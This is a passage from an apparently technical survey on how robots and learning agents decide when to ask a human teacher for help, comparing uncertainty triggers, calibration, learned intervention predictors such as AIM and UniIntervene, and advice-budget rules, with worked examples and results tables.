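A threshold set by ranking the scores of past states works the same whether the scores are in dollars or cents, because multiplying every score by 100 doesn't change their order. But such a threshold controls how often the agent asks for help, not how much risk it takes. Suppose a robot arm asks on the riskiest 10 of every 1,000 steps. Early in training, 50 of the 1,000 might be dangerous, and the arm would miss at least 40 of them. Later, only two might be dangerous, and at least eight of its requests would be unnecessary. The supervisor therefore has to adjust the rate as the agent improves, or as more fragile objects come into the house.

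In *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues (2026) train a simulated car to cross junctions that have no traffic lights. The car asks for advice when either kind of uncertainty exceeds a moving threshold, set at a percentile of its recent values.

The car predicts a range of possible returns for each action, and both uncertainty measures use only the bad end of that range. Epistemic uncertainty is how much the heads disagree about the average of the worst outcomes. Aleatoric uncertainty is how widely those outcomes vary for the action the car is about to take. Unlike in HULA, where it could, a chance of an unusually good result therefore doesn't trigger a request for help.

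The teacher was a rule-based program that knew the position of every vehicle. Once the car asked, it followed the program for a set number of steps and then had to drive alone for a set number before it could ask again. The teacher was available only during training, and the table gives the share of junctions the trained car then crossed successfully:

| Advice during training | Moderate traffic | Heaviest traffic |
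|---|---|---|
| **None** | 67.0% | 55.3% |
| **1 step, then 1 alone** | 67.3% | 52.7% |
| **5 steps, then 5 alone** | 73.5% | 60.7% |
| **10 steps, then 20 alone** | 65.9% | 53.4% |

The trigger made no clear difference when each request brought only one step of advice. Abouelazm and colleagues explain that one step of a lane change doesn't show the car how to complete it. When the limit on advice rose from 50% to 75% of training, the car's success rate in moderate traffic fell to 64.2%. The best gains were 5 to 7 percentage points, and results typically varied by about 5 points between runs, so the ranking of similar settings is uncertain.

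The researchers also tried aleatoric uncertainty as a safety check after training. The car braked to a stop whenever its uncertainty exceeded the 90th percentile from earlier tests. Success at junctions in moderate traffic rose from 73.5% to 76%, a small change compared with the variation between runs.

### Calibration

A threshold based on past states only requires the agent's confidence scores to rank states correctly. But to weigh the downsides of asking against those of acting alone, the agent needs an accurate probability of success. An agent is *calibrated* if its reported confidence matches how often it succeeds, so that it succeeds about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence.

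The owner can check this by having the arm carry 1,000 weighted plastic copies of mugs and vases and comparing its reported confidence with the results:

| Reported confidence | Carries | Drops | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| **99.5%** | 600 | 18 | 97% |
| **97%** | 250 | 15 | 94% |
| **90%** | 100 | 15 | 85% |
| **70%** | 50 | 20 | 60% |

The arm ranks the carries correctly but is overconfident at every level. Its *expected calibration error*, the average gap between reported and actual success weighted by the number of carries at each level, is 3.25 percentage points. Even an error that seems small can matter, depending on where the asking threshold lies.

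When the arm reports 99.5% confidence with a $500 vase, it estimates a 0.5% chance of a drop. That is below the 1.4% threshold, so it carries the vase without asking for help. The real chance is 3%, so each carry loses $15 on average, when asking would have cost $7. If all 600 of those carries had involved real vases, not asking would have cost an extra $4,800. For a $20 mug, the threshold is 11%, and the arm decides wrongly only in the 90% row, where each wrong decision costs an extra 80 cents.

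The simplest fix is to replace each confidence the arm reports with the success rate measured at that confidence, so that 99.5% becomes 97%. But calibration alone doesn't make a confidence score useful. The arm succeeded in 93.2% of all carries, so it would be perfectly calibrated if it reported 93.2% every time. It would then ask for help with every vase and no mugs, no matter how well it had gripped them.

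Good calibration on average can also hide a dangerous error. Suppose a robot arm reports 98% confidence for each of 900 mugs and 100 vases, then drops nine mugs and eleven vases. It has dropped 2% of the pieces, as predicted, but 11% of the vases. The owner should therefore check expensive or irreversible cases separately. That takes many trials, because even 100 vases without a drop are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 3%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1.4% would take about 213 successes in a row, and the result would apply only to vases and conditions like those in the test.

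In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) study a robot that uses a vision-language model (a model trained on images and text) to choose between possible movements. When none of the movements would work, the uncalibrated model was sometimes overconfident and chose one instead of rejecting them all. Calibrating the choice with conformal prediction, which uses past errors to decide how many options to keep open, improved results by 30% in tasks with ambiguous instructions.

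### Sure and wrong, unsure and safe

Calibration can't fix a confidence measure that responds to something other than the need for help. This is a common problem when an agent has two equally good options. If a box blocks a robot arm's path, the teacher might sometimes go left and sometimes right. A classifier trained on these demonstrations never becomes confident about either direction, and Chernova and Veloso note that the agent would keep asking there. Copies of a policy can also disagree about which way to go, and ThriftyDAgger would count that disagreement as novelty. Asking doesn't help here, because both routes are safe.

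Yuan and colleagues make the same point about the many ways to grasp a cup. Their robot generates several possible movements, predicts where each would lead and describes the results in words. A vision-language model then compares the descriptions with the instruction. If the robot is confident that a movement does what the person wants, it goes ahead. If several different results could fit the instruction, it asks which one the person meant. If none fits, it asks the person to take control and correct its movements, which is much more demanding than answering a quick question.

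An agent can also be sure and wrong, like the arm whose first thirty quick swings all happened to succeed. If RCMP's heads all learn from those swings, none of them has ever seen a failure, and they all settle on nearly the same high value. HULA finds almost no variation in the return. ThriftyDAgger predicts little risk and sees nothing novel. The definitions of the four measures imply these responses from a well-trained arm:

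| Situation | Action confidence | Disagreement (RCMP) | Spread of return (HULA) | Novelty and risk (ThriftyDAgger) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Two equally good routes** | Asks | Acts | Acts | May ask |
| **Unfamiliar vase** | Asks if the distance test detects it | Asks | Unreliable | Asks |
| **Familiar gap where it nearly always fails** | Acts | Acts | Acts | Asks |
| **Rare failure it has never experienced** | Acts | Acts | Acts | Acts |

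No combination of the four would detect the rare failure. The arm has to learn about it another way, such as from a person's warning about vases or the random checks in Plaut and colleagues' algorithm. A wrongly learned goal is even harder to detect, because the agent's confidence that it will reach that goal may be justified.

In experiments, measures of an agent's confidence have both missed danger and triggered unnecessary requests for help. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* describes a simulated drive in which the variance of the agent's actions gave no warning of a safety violation but later triggered a request for help while the agent was driving correctly.

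Such a measure can still be useful where its errors do little harm. *VR-DAgger* (2026) runs a robot's network several times with random parts switched off and measures how much the proposed actions vary. It does this only for attempts that have already failed, then shows a person short clips around the three most uncertain moments so they can correct the robot's actions. A badly chosen clip wastes a little viewing time. The method saves the person from watching whole recordings, but it can't prevent the failures.

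No confidence measure has proved best in general, so a designer can't assume that one that worked in one task will work in another. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) compared 23 methods for deciding when to hand over control, across 19 simulated environments. The agents had mastered their training tasks without an expert, and then faced unfamiliar tasks with one available. No method was consistently better than the others, and all fell well short of a near-optimal rule that the researchers trained with access to the expert and the test tasks. The researchers traced the gap to the simple kinds of rule the methods could learn, rather than to how the methods chose among candidate rules.

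Confidence measures also don't account for whether the teacher can help. A robot stuck in a tunnel may correctly estimate that it will fail alone, but asking is pointless if the operator can't find a way out either. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier triggers, including PAINT's, because they rely on the robot's own competence, uncertainty or risk and don't account for how much a person's help would improve the result. Estimating that improvement requires a record of what happened when people helped before.

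## Learning from past interventions when to ask

A designer who can't find a good confidence formula can use records of when people took over from the agent. These records can help the designer set the threshold for an existing measure. The designer can also use them to train a new measure that predicts when a person would want to step in.

Kelly and colleagues used an expert's takeovers to set a threshold for a test car's doubt, which they defined as the disagreement among the neural networks that drove it. Whenever the expert took the wheel, the system stored the current doubt. The threshold was the average of the last quarter of these values, recorded when the car drove most like its fully trained version. After 40 takeovers, for example, it would be the average of the last ten. Kelly and colleagues used the threshold to judge where the trained car was likely to drive badly, and suggested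 that a later system could use it to switch to a more cautious controller. The threshold is based on data rather than a guess, but it misses cases where the networks agree on a wrong action.

### Predicting when the teacher would take over

*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* learns the measure itself. Its method, AIM, trains a network to score how likely the teacher would be to take over if the agent took action a in state s. A score near −1 means the teacher would probably leave the agent alone, and a score near +1 means the teacher would probably step in. The score is called a *proxy Q-function* because the network learns it much like a Q-value, although it doesn't predict reward.

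AIM works as follows:

1. The teacher watches the agent's first two attempts and takes over when necessary. The system stores each state in which the teacher acted, along with the teacher's action.
2. AIM labels the teacher's action in each stored state −1. It then checks what the current agent would do there, and labels that action +1 if it differs from the teacher's by more than a limit ε.
3. The network learns to match these labels and spreads the scores to states where the teacher has never acted.
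4. The agent works alone until its next action scores above a threshold β. The teacher then takes over.
5. The agent gets control back once the action it would have taken is within ε of the teacher's.

The network learns the labels by minimising this loss:

average of (Q(s, a_h) + 1)² + average of f × (Q(s, a_r) − 1)²

Here a_h is the teacher's action and a_r is the agent's. The switch f is 1 if the squared distance between them is more than ε, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the owner carries a vase at 10 cm per second, the arm would carry it at 50, and ε is 25. The squared distance is 1,600, so f is 1, and training pushes the score for 10 cm per second towards −1 and the score for 50 towards +1. Once the arm has learned to carry vases at 12 cm per second, the squared distance is 4 and f is 0. Only the −1 label remains, so the score falls and the arm stops asking about vases. A novelty measure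 would also fall as the arm handled more vases, even if the arm still carried them too fast.

These labels cover only the states in which the teacher has acted. A second loss spreads the scores to other states:

(Q(s, a) − γ max Q(s′, a′))²

The second loss pulls the score of each action towards γ times the highest score in the next state. If γ is 0.99 and an action just before a collision scores +1, an action ten steps earlier can score about 0.90, which gives the agent time to ask. In the driving tests, removing this loss reduced the trained agent's success rate from 82% to 57%.

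AIM sets β so that 5% of the agent's stored states score above it, and updates β after each demonstration. The designer still has to choose this rate, as with ThriftyDAgger. The limit ε is the average squared distance between the agent's and the teacher's actions in the stored demonstrations.

### Two moments on a simulated road

AIM is meant to correct the errors of a trigger that requests help based on the variance of the agent's actions. In the MetaDrive simulator, that trigger failed to request help when the car ahead of an inexperienced agent suddenly turned right. It also requested help unnecessarily when a more experienced agent entered a curve that the teacher trusted it to handle.

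The researchers then compared methods that could each use up to 2,000 steps of the teacher's time. MetaDrive required the agent to reach a destination through heavy traffic, and a second task required it to find its way through a grid of rooms. The agents worked alone in the final tests:

| Method | Success in MetaDrive | Success in the rooms | Teacher's actions (MetaDrive, rooms) |
|---|---|---|---|
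| **AIM** | 82% | 63% | 1,900 and 400 |
| **ThriftyDAgger** | 58% | 42% | 2,000 and 2,000 |
| **HG-DAgger** | 61% | 20% | 900 and 200, while watching every step |
| **The teacher itself** | 84% | 78% | |

In MetaDrive, AIM asked for help at least as often as ThriftyDAgger. The teacher controlled 24% of its steps, compared with 21% for ThriftyDAgger, but the agent learned more from that help. In a simpler test on a road with traffic cones and a roadblock, AIM was asking only near those obstacles after 2,000 training steps. After 4,000, it had stopped asking, while ThriftyDAgger still asked near both obstacles.

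The teacher in these experiments was not a person but a program that had practised for 20 million steps. In the first two attempts, it took over whenever its action differed enough from the agent's. AIM assumes this same rule, so the results show that AIM can learn the rule but not that people follow it. The participants studied by Teegavarapu and colleagues reacted more to stalled progress than to single actions. Their corrections also often differed from what the trained arm eventually did, because a task can have several good solutions, such as grasping an object from the left or the right. AIM would label the arm's grasp +1 just because the person preferred the other side.

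### Asking when progress stops

If people step in when progress stalls, an agent can watch for stalls itself. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and J H, 2025) tests a simple version of this called SPARQ. The agent tracks a measure of progress, such as the average return or the distance to the goal, and asks for help if the measure gets worse by more than a set amount or doesn't improve for a set number of steps. After each request it has to wait before asking again, and its total number of requests is limited.

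Muraleedharan and J H suggest that an agent wait before asking for help until it has gone without improvement for as many steps as one or two typical attempts take. If improvement is measured by average return, this rule detects when the agent has stopped learning, but not when the current attempt is going wrong. A robot arm whose average return was still rising could drop a vase without asking for help.

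In the test, a simulated arm learned to pick up a cube over 50,000 steps:

| When the arm asked | Final success | Share of request budget used |
|---|---|---|
| **Never** | 61% | 0% |
| **At random** | 100% | 12.6% |
| **SPARQ** | 100% | 13.2% |
| **Always** | 100% | 26.6% |

SPARQ and random asking both needed half as many requests as always asking. Muraleedharan and J H explain that the task was so simple that help was about equally useful at many moments. They still prefer SPARQ because it spreads its requests more evenly, but this experiment provides no evidence that it chooses better moments than chance.

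Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2026), in *Reward-DAgger*, instead look for trouble within a single attempt. A general-purpose model watches the robot's camera images, reads the instruction and estimates how much of the task is complete, from 0 to 1. The robot then checks the trend using a *rank correlation*, which is +1 if progress rises throughout a period, −1 if it falls throughout, and close to 0 if it has no steady direction. Either of two patterns triggers a request:

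- **A drop:** over the last 75 steps, the correlation is below −0.9 and progress has fallen by at least 0.05 from its highest point.
- **A plateau:** over the last 225 steps, the correlation is below 0.

The first pattern suits cases where an object slips out of the gripper, and the second suits cases where the robot keeps missing its grasp. The person who takes over keeps control until the attempt ends, and between rounds the robot trains on the corrections.

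Because the progress estimate doesn't depend on how the robot's policy works, the same settings can work for many robots and tasks. In simulation, Li and colleagues found that settings chosen on three tasks were, on average, as accurate on a fourth as settings chosen for that task, though they typically triggered about 7% later. Settings chosen on only one task were less reliable.

They then used the settings from simulation on a real robot arm, with a person taking over by remote control. Each figure is the share of 20 attempts that the robot completed alone, before training and after two rounds of corrections:

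| Task | Before | Reward-DAgger | ThriftyDAgger | Diff-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stack blocks** | 65% | 80% | 55% | 70% |
| **Put a marker in a cup** | 20% | 40% | 25% | 40% |
| **Move bread to a bowl** | 35% | 45% | 50% | 30% |
| **Empty a basket** | 75% | 90% | 80% | 80% |

Diff-DAgger asks for help when the robot's policy is uncertain about its next movement. Reward-DAgger did best or tied for best on three tasks, but each attempt counts for five percentage points, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

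Measuring progress gives poor warning of sudden damage. A quick swing moves a vase towards the shelf faster than a slow carry, so it scores higher on a progress measure until the vase flies out of the robot's grip. Reward-DAgger also can't check for a drop in estimated progress until it has 75 estimates, so it can't request help before then. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method asks only after signs of failure appear, which limits its use where the risks are high or recovery is difficult. They suggest adding a model that predicts the results of an action before the robot takes it.

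### Learning where help makes a difference

A stalled robot may recover by itself, and a person may not know how to free it. Jiang and colleagues trained a robot to account for both possibilities when exploring tunnels and other difficult places. Their training data included 134 simulated runs, which recorded how much new ground the robot covered alone and after a person suggested a route. A network learned from these data to predict the robot's progress with and without help.

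The same network learned when to send an alert. It earned 1 point for each step that explored new ground and lost 1 for each step that didn't. An alert that led to useful help earned between 6 and 11 points, depending on how much ground the robot then covered. The network lost 1 point for an alert if nobody responded and the robot made progress anyway.

Jiang and colleagues replayed each of 40 simulated situations with and without help to check that the help itself made a difference. The robot explored 7.7 m² more with help. The researchers then had 20 people supervise a real four-legged robot while checking objects it had detected. Each person worked for ten minutes without alerts, ten with the learned alerts and ten with a fixed rule. The fixed rule sent an alert when the robot had moved less than 4 cm for 12 seconds or explored nothing new for 10 seconds.

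| Alerts | Area explored | Alerts per session | Alerts followed by useful help |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 569 m² | | |
| **Fixed rule** | 596 m² | 17.0 | 47% |
| **Learned** | 678 m² | 10.7 | 63% |

Participants also reported the lowest workload with the learned alerts. This is better evidence than AIM's that a learned trigger works with people, but the network learned from exploration alone. Nothing in its training would have led a robot that was covering new ground quickly to send an alert, even if it was about to drive over a ledge.

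### Calling a program before a person

People can also help a robot throughout its training. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system in which a person first demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times, then watches the robot practise and takes over with a SpaceMouse, a controller that moves the arm in three dimensions. The robot learns from these corrections as well as from its own attempts, and a classifier rewards it only when it completes the task.

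After 1 to 2.5 hours of training with HIL-SERL, robots performed almost perfectly at tasks such as assembling parts of a computer or flipping an object in a pan. Their success rate was on average about twice that of robots trained by imitation on the same amount of human data. But like HG-DAgger, HIL-SERL needs a person to watch throughout.

Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, try to pass most of this work to a program. A model trained on recordings of successes and failures estimates the robot's progress V, from 0 to 1. The system then adds up how far recent progress has fallen short of an expected rate:

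R = (1 − V) × Σ 0.9^i × (0.005 − ΔV_i)

The sum covers the last eight steps, and ΔV_i is the change in V that occurred i steps ago. Suppose the arm has been gaining 0.01 per step and then stops making progress. The sum stays negative for three stalled steps and turns positive on the fourth. If the arm instead loses 0.01 on one step and gains 0.01 on each of the others, the sum stays negative, so a small setback doesn't count as a stall.

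Another function turns R into a score. The system steps in when the score is at least 0.5, which happens when R is zero or more. The factor (1 − V) is meant to make the trigger less sensitive near the end of a task, but at this threshold it changes only the size of R, not its sign. In practice, a network estimates R from camera images and recent progress, so the system's decisions can differ somewhat from those the formula would give.

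The system's training examples come from old recordings, not from human takeovers. The designers wrote rules to search the recordings for declines, plateaus and sudden drops, and labelled those moments as times to step in. When the trigger fires, the system finds a similar situation in its memory, looks up a better state that the robot later reached, and makes eight movements towards it. A person still has to watch for unsafe or unfamiliar situations.

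On five tasks with a real arm, robots trained with UniIntervene succeeded in 88% of test attempts, compared with 81% for HIL-SERL. People controlled 14.6% of training steps with UniIntervene and 34.3% with HIL-SERL. With 100 test attempts for each method, the difference in success rate could easily be due to chance, but the reduction in human control is large. Deng and colleagues note that the trigger can fire too early or too late if the progress estimate is wrong, and that recovery is less reliable for failures that are not in the memory.

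### Learning when to hand control back

A system that learns when to call for help also needs a rule for ending it. Most of the methods so far use a fixed one:

| Method | When the agent gets control back |
|---|---|
| **HG-DAgger** | The person presses a button |
| **AIM** | The agent would do nearly the same as the teacher |
| **Reward-DAgger** | The next attempt begins |
| **UniIntervene** | Eight corrective movements are complete, unless the trigger fires again |

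Each rule can return control too early or too late. If the owner pauses halfway through securing a loose vase and the robot would also have paused, AIM counts this as agreement and returns control to the robot before the vase is safe. Reward-DAgger avoids this mistake, but the owner has to finish tasks that the robot could have completed.

In *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), the system learns both decisions together. A scheduler repeatedly chooses whether to give control to the robot's learned policy or to one of two helpers. One helper is a program that steers the arm back towards a successful demonstration, and the other, CodePolicy, is a program that plans movements from the estimated positions of objects. The scheduler learns the value of each choice from the reward that follows, minus penalties for using either helper and for taking a long time. It returns control to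 the learned policy when it rates that policy above the available helpers.

If CodePolicy succeeds early in training and the learned policy fails, the scheduler may keep choosing CodePolicy and get no evidence that the learned policy has improved. The system therefore regularly tests the robot by making it work unaided for a set number of steps. The robot passes if it covers enough of the demonstrated path without straying too far from it. For example, if the demonstration covers 20 cm in that time and the required share is 80%, the robot must advance at least 16 cm along the path. Repeated passes make the next tests longer, while straying or unsafe behaviour makes them shorter.

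Lin and colleagues trained one real arm on five tasks, including inserting a USB plug and folding a towel:

| Method | Average success | Training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| **UniIntervene++** | 89.67% | 0.77% |
| **UniIntervene** | 83.67% | 18.84% |
| **HIL-SERL** | 83.67% | 54.03% |

On the ring-moving task, the learned policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% during training, and its success rate when working alone rose from zero to 88%. Across all five tasks, programs and people together controlled 56% of the training steps. Without the helper program, CodePolicy, the robot failed every attempt on both tasks where the researchers tested this. A scheduler that chose at random with fixed probabilities reached 75% and 80% on those tasks, compared with 88% and 85% for the learned scheduler. Much of the benefit therefore came from having a good helper program, which somebody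 has to build for each new kind of task.

The 0.77% also leaves out the time a person spends standing by. Training on the ring took 131 minutes, and a person controlled 0.3% of the steps, or about 24 seconds. But someone had to be ready to take over if the robot did something unsafe, and most takeovers came early in training. Controlling the arm so briefly saves an owner little time if they have to stay beside it for two hours.

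The rate of human control also depends on how the operators behave. In a whiteboard-wiping task, operators using HIL-SERL controlled 30.5% of the steps in the UniIntervene experiments and 63.1% in the later experiments, although both used the same type of arm. This makes rates from different studies hard to compare. *Physical AI* also warns that fewer interventions aren't an improvement if failures increase, and recommends recording which steps the robot controlled and which the person controlled.

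### Dangers missing from the record

A trigger learned from takeovers can respond to signs that nobody wrote into a formula, such as a car ahead starting to turn. It can also let the agent ask less often as it improves, without anyone adjusting the trigger. But the trigger copies the judgement of the people it learned from. If the owner never notices hairline cracks, the record contains no takeovers for cracked vases, and the arm learns to carry them without asking.

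Some dangers are missing from the record because they haven't happened yet. If a certain kind of slip occurs once in 1,000 carries and the owner has supervised 200, there is an 82% chance that the record contains no example of it. The network's prediction then depends on situations that look similar, and it can be badly wrong. Saunders and colleagues built a blocking classifier that failed this way when an agent found a corner of the screen that the classifier's examples didn't cover.

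Collecting more data doesn't necessarily fill these gaps. After the first two attempts, AIM stores new demonstrations only when the agent asks for help. If its score doesn't reflect a danger, the agent doesn't call the teacher, so it gets no demonstration of the right action and the score is unlikely to change. Random checks, like those in Plaut and colleagues' algorithm, can supply the missing demonstrations. If the owner watches one carry in ten, chosen at random, a weak grip that occurs once in 100 carries will come up in a check about once in 1,000 carries. By then the arm will have used that grip about ten times, which may be acceptable with mugs but not with vases.

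## Allowing for the teacher's confidence and mistakes

A trigger based only on the agent can send a request to a teacher who has no good answer. When the arm asks how to grip a cracked vase, the owner may be just as unsure, or may confidently choose a grip that will break it. The cost rule represents both problems with one number, q, the chance of a loss if the teacher decides. But q varies between situations, and the teacher can only sometimes tell when it is high.

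### Spending a limited number of answers

*Importance advising* is Torrey and Taylor's rule of saving a limited budget of advice for states where the teacher's Q-values are far apart. The gap runs from the best action to the worst:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

The teacher gives advice whenever I(s) is above a threshold, until the budget runs out. Under *early advising*, a simpler rule, the teacher uses the budget on the first states the learner meets.

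Suppose the arm has to shelve 95 mugs and 5 vases in random order. Without advice, it would swing them all quickly, and the owner is willing to advise it ten times. With early advising, the owner advises on the first ten pieces, which include an average of 0.5 vases, and saves about $8.56. With importance advising and a threshold of $1, the owner advises only on the five vases, where the gap is $9.52, and saves $47.60 using half of the ten chances to advise.

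The formula counts the worst possible action, even if the arm would never choose it. If the arm can also open its gripper in mid-air, the gap for a mug rises from 40 cents to $20.98, and the owner uses the budget on mugs again. The owner wastes less of it if they know what the arm intends to do, because they can stay silent when it already plans a slow carry. Amir and colleagues found that sharing the intended action improved learning under every rule they tested it with, but it also took more of the teacher's attention.

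### The agent asks for attention, and the teacher decides whether to answer

Importance advising requires the teacher to look at every state. Amir and colleagues avoided this by having the learner ask for attention before the teacher decides whether to advise. The teacher then corrects only important mistakes. After giving advice, the teacher keeps watching until the learner no longer needs help, then stops until the learner asks again.

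The natural design, in which the learner asks when it is unsure, worked badly. Learners that asked when their Q-values were close together, or when a state was unfamiliar, did worse than learners that asked at random half the time, and they took up more of the teacher's attention. Close Q-values often mean that the choice of action matters little, so the teacher looked and usually decided not to advise.

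The best learner asked when its own Q-values were far apart, which it treated as a sign that the state mattered. It learned about as well as a learner whose teacher watched every move, and its teacher had to look at 11% fewer states (64,711 instead of 72,382). However, the teaching period lasted 140 games, about 50 games longer. This trade-off suits an owner who is at home anyway better than an expert who has travelled to a laboratory to train a robot.

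The saving grew to about 92,000 states when the learner had practised alone for 300 games beforehand instead of 100, because its estimates of importance were better. Relying on the learner's own estimates is a weakness in risky situations. An arm whose first thirty quick swings all succeeded estimates little difference between swinging and carrying a vase, so it doesn't ask for attention and the owner's better judgement goes unused.

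Unfamiliarity was a more useful signal when the learner had practised in a version of the game without power pellets, the items that let Pac-Man eat ghosts, because states near the pellets were then both new and important. Amir and colleagues also expect uncertainty and unfamiliarity to work better in tasks where the learner can recover from most mistakes, such as mapping new territory.

### Comparing two confidences

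A system can also compare how much the learner and the teacher each know about a state. Torrey and Taylor (2012), in *Towards Student/Teacher Learning in Sequential Decision Tasks*, gave the teacher this chance of offering advice:

p(s) = min(1 − c_s / (c_t + d), ψ)

Here c_s and c_t count how often the student and the teacher have changed their Q-values in that state. ψ is an upper limit that falls over time, and a larger d makes the teacher keep advising longer. A teacher with no experience of the state never gives advice. Suppose an older arm is training a new one, d is 0 and ψ is 0.9. If the older arm has 40 updates for vases and the new one has 10, the chance of advice is 75%, and it falls to zero when the new arm also reaches 40.

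The teachers in this study were programs trained for only 20 episodes, so they were far from expert. In a maze, learners did about as well as they did under a rule that gave advice at the same rate everywhere, but they used roughly a hundredth of the advice. In a task where they had to drive a weak car up a hill, they learned faster than under that rule.

When several agents learn in the same environment, none has to be the teacher all the time. In *Simultaneously Learning and Advising in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Da Silva, Glatt and Costa measured each agent's confidence in a state by how often it had visited that state. An agent is likely to ask for advice in states it has rarely visited and to give it in states it has visited often. They report in *An Advising Framework for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2017) that such advice improved learning in simulated robot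 soccer, although the advisers were still learning.

Counting visits is impractical when an agent sees the world through a camera, because no two images are identical. İlhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana (2019), in *Teaching on a Budget in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replace the count with a prediction error. Each agent has a fixed network with random settings and a second network that learns to reproduce its outputs on the states the agent trains on. The error is therefore small in familiar states and large in new ones. An exchange has these steps:

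1. An agent whose error is above the asking threshold sends a request to all the others, if it has requests left.
2. Each of the others checks its own error for the same state and answers only if it judges itself experienced enough and has answers left.
3. The agent takes the action that most of them recommend, and breaks ties at random.
4. If nobody answers, the agent follows its own policy.

With an asking threshold of 0.5 and an answering threshold of 0.2, an arm with an error of 0.7 asks, one with 0.1 answers, and one with 0.4 does neither. İlhan and colleagues tested the scheme with three agents that had to cover three landmarks on a small grid, and concluded only that it may be useful and needs more study. The scheme also measures experience rather than skill, so an arm that has swung a thousand mugs too fast would still qualify to give advice about mugs.

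*Methodical Advice Collection and Reuse in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sahir, Das and colleagues, 2022) also uses two uncertainties, the learner's own and that of a network trained on past answers to imitate the teacher. Neither is the teacher's own uncertainty. The learner asks the real teacher when its uncertainty is high. Once it has used up its budget of questions, it can consult the network instead, if the network's uncertainty is low.

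Reusing advice helped, but the new rule for when to ask brought no clear further gain. In Pong, the average score over training was −7.1 without advice, −4.1 with the new rule alone and 2.1 with the rule and reuse together. An earlier reuse method, which relied only on the imitation's uncertainty, scored 1.7, and the two reuse methods did not differ significantly in any of the five games. An imitation also repeats the teacher's mistakes, and a few dozen identical wrong answers can make it highly confident in them.

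### Four combinations of confidence

Put together, the two confidences suggest different actions:

| | Teacher sure | Teacher unsure |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent sure** | Act if they agree. If they disagree, hold still and compare their records | Act alone if the agent has a good record in similar cases and people can afford the loss. Otherwise ask someone else |
| **Agent unsure** | Follow the teacher, if their past answers in similar cases were good | Stop, take a step that can be undone, or find another teacher |

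The top row rarely comes up in an agent-gated system, because an agent that is sure doesn't ask and never learns what the teacher thinks. The designer has to create these cases, for example with random checks.

The bottom right-hand case is the most dangerous, and most of these schemes handle it badly. When no confident advice is available, the learners of İlhan and of Sahir and their colleagues carry on with their own policy. That does no harm in a video game, but with a vase, the arm would go ahead even though neither it nor the teacher knows what to do.

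Suppose the arm has to move a cracked $500 vase. It estimates that it has a 20% chance of breaking the vase. The owner would have a 15% chance, and a restorer, who would charge $30, would have a 2% chance.

| Who decides | Price of asking | Average breakage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Arm** | $0 | $100 | $100 |
| **Owner** | $2 | $75 | $77 |
| **Restorer** | $30 | $10 | $40 |

The cost rule compares only the arm and the owner, so it favours a request that still loses $77 on average. An agent should therefore treat an unsure answer as a reason to look for other options rather than as permission.

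Stopping is one of these options, but it is worthwhile only if something will change. If leaving the vase on the table for a day costs $5 in delay and carries a 0.5% risk of someone knocking it over, the wait costs $7.50. That is worthwhile if the restorer is visiting tomorrow and will charge $10 instead of $30, since the total falls to about $27.50. It is a waste if the same two people will face the same question in the morning. An arm can't choose to stop once the vase is slipping from its grip, so it should check whether it is unsure before it lifts the vase.

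A reversible step can reduce the doubt. The arm could photograph the crack from several sides, or practise the movement with a plastic copy. Lifting the real vase one centimetre above a foam pad may widen the crack, even though that step looks reversible too.

Adding another teacher helps most when the teachers make different mistakes. If three people are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 89.6% of the time. The majority is no better than any one of them if they all make the same mistakes, for example because they learned the same wrong grip from the same video. *Learning from Multiple Independent Advisors in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ganapathi Subramanian, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) showed in three test environments that agents can combine several advisers' expertise and learn to ignore bad advice.

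### Teachers who are wrong about part of the task

A person can be reliable about most of a task and wrong about one step. Scherf, Turan and Koert, in *Learning from Unreliable Human Action Advice in Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, therefore calculate trust separately for each state. It is the lowest of three scores between 0 and 1:

- **Consistency:** the share of the last ten answers in this state that recommended the same action, rescaled so that half or less scores 0 and all ten score 1.
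- **Later reward:** how the best result after following this advice compares with the best and worst results overall.
- **Behaviour:** how quickly the person answered and how little their face moved.

If the owner recommended a padded grip in eight of ten answers, the consistency score is (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 0.6. If the other scores are 0.9 and 0.3, trust is 0.3, and the arm rejects the advice and follows its own policy at least 70% of the time.

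A score based on consistency cannot flag a mistake in the teacher's first answer, because there is nothing to compare it with. A score based on the later reward exposes bad advice only after the arm has followed it and may already have broken the vase. A score based on the teacher's behaviour can warn of a mistake from the first answer, but only if people feel unsure when they are wrong.

Scherf and colleagues tested that last condition with 28 people who advised a robot on sorting objects into boxes. In one task, the objects and boxes had matching colours, but the correct rule depended on weight, which the participants didn't know. Many of them chose the wrong boxes, and they gave this advice slightly faster than other advice (a median of 1.60 seconds against 1.81). In another task, people knew that weight mattered, but they took 2.56 seconds to judge unfamiliar objects and 1.17 to judge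 familiar ones. Slow answers can therefore help a robot detect guesses, but not false beliefs. Facial movements didn't separate sure answers from unsure ones clearly enough to be useful.

Simulations showed the same limit. When the teacher gave varying wrong advice in one square of a grid, an agent that scored advice by its consistency and the reward that followed learned faster than one that lost trust in all advice at the same rate. When the teacher repeated the same wrong advice, the two scores gave no advantage. Simulated signs of the teacher's doubt helped in that case, but if half of the wrong answers looked confident, the agent learned more slowly than with no advice.

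### Advice that comes with a degree of certainty

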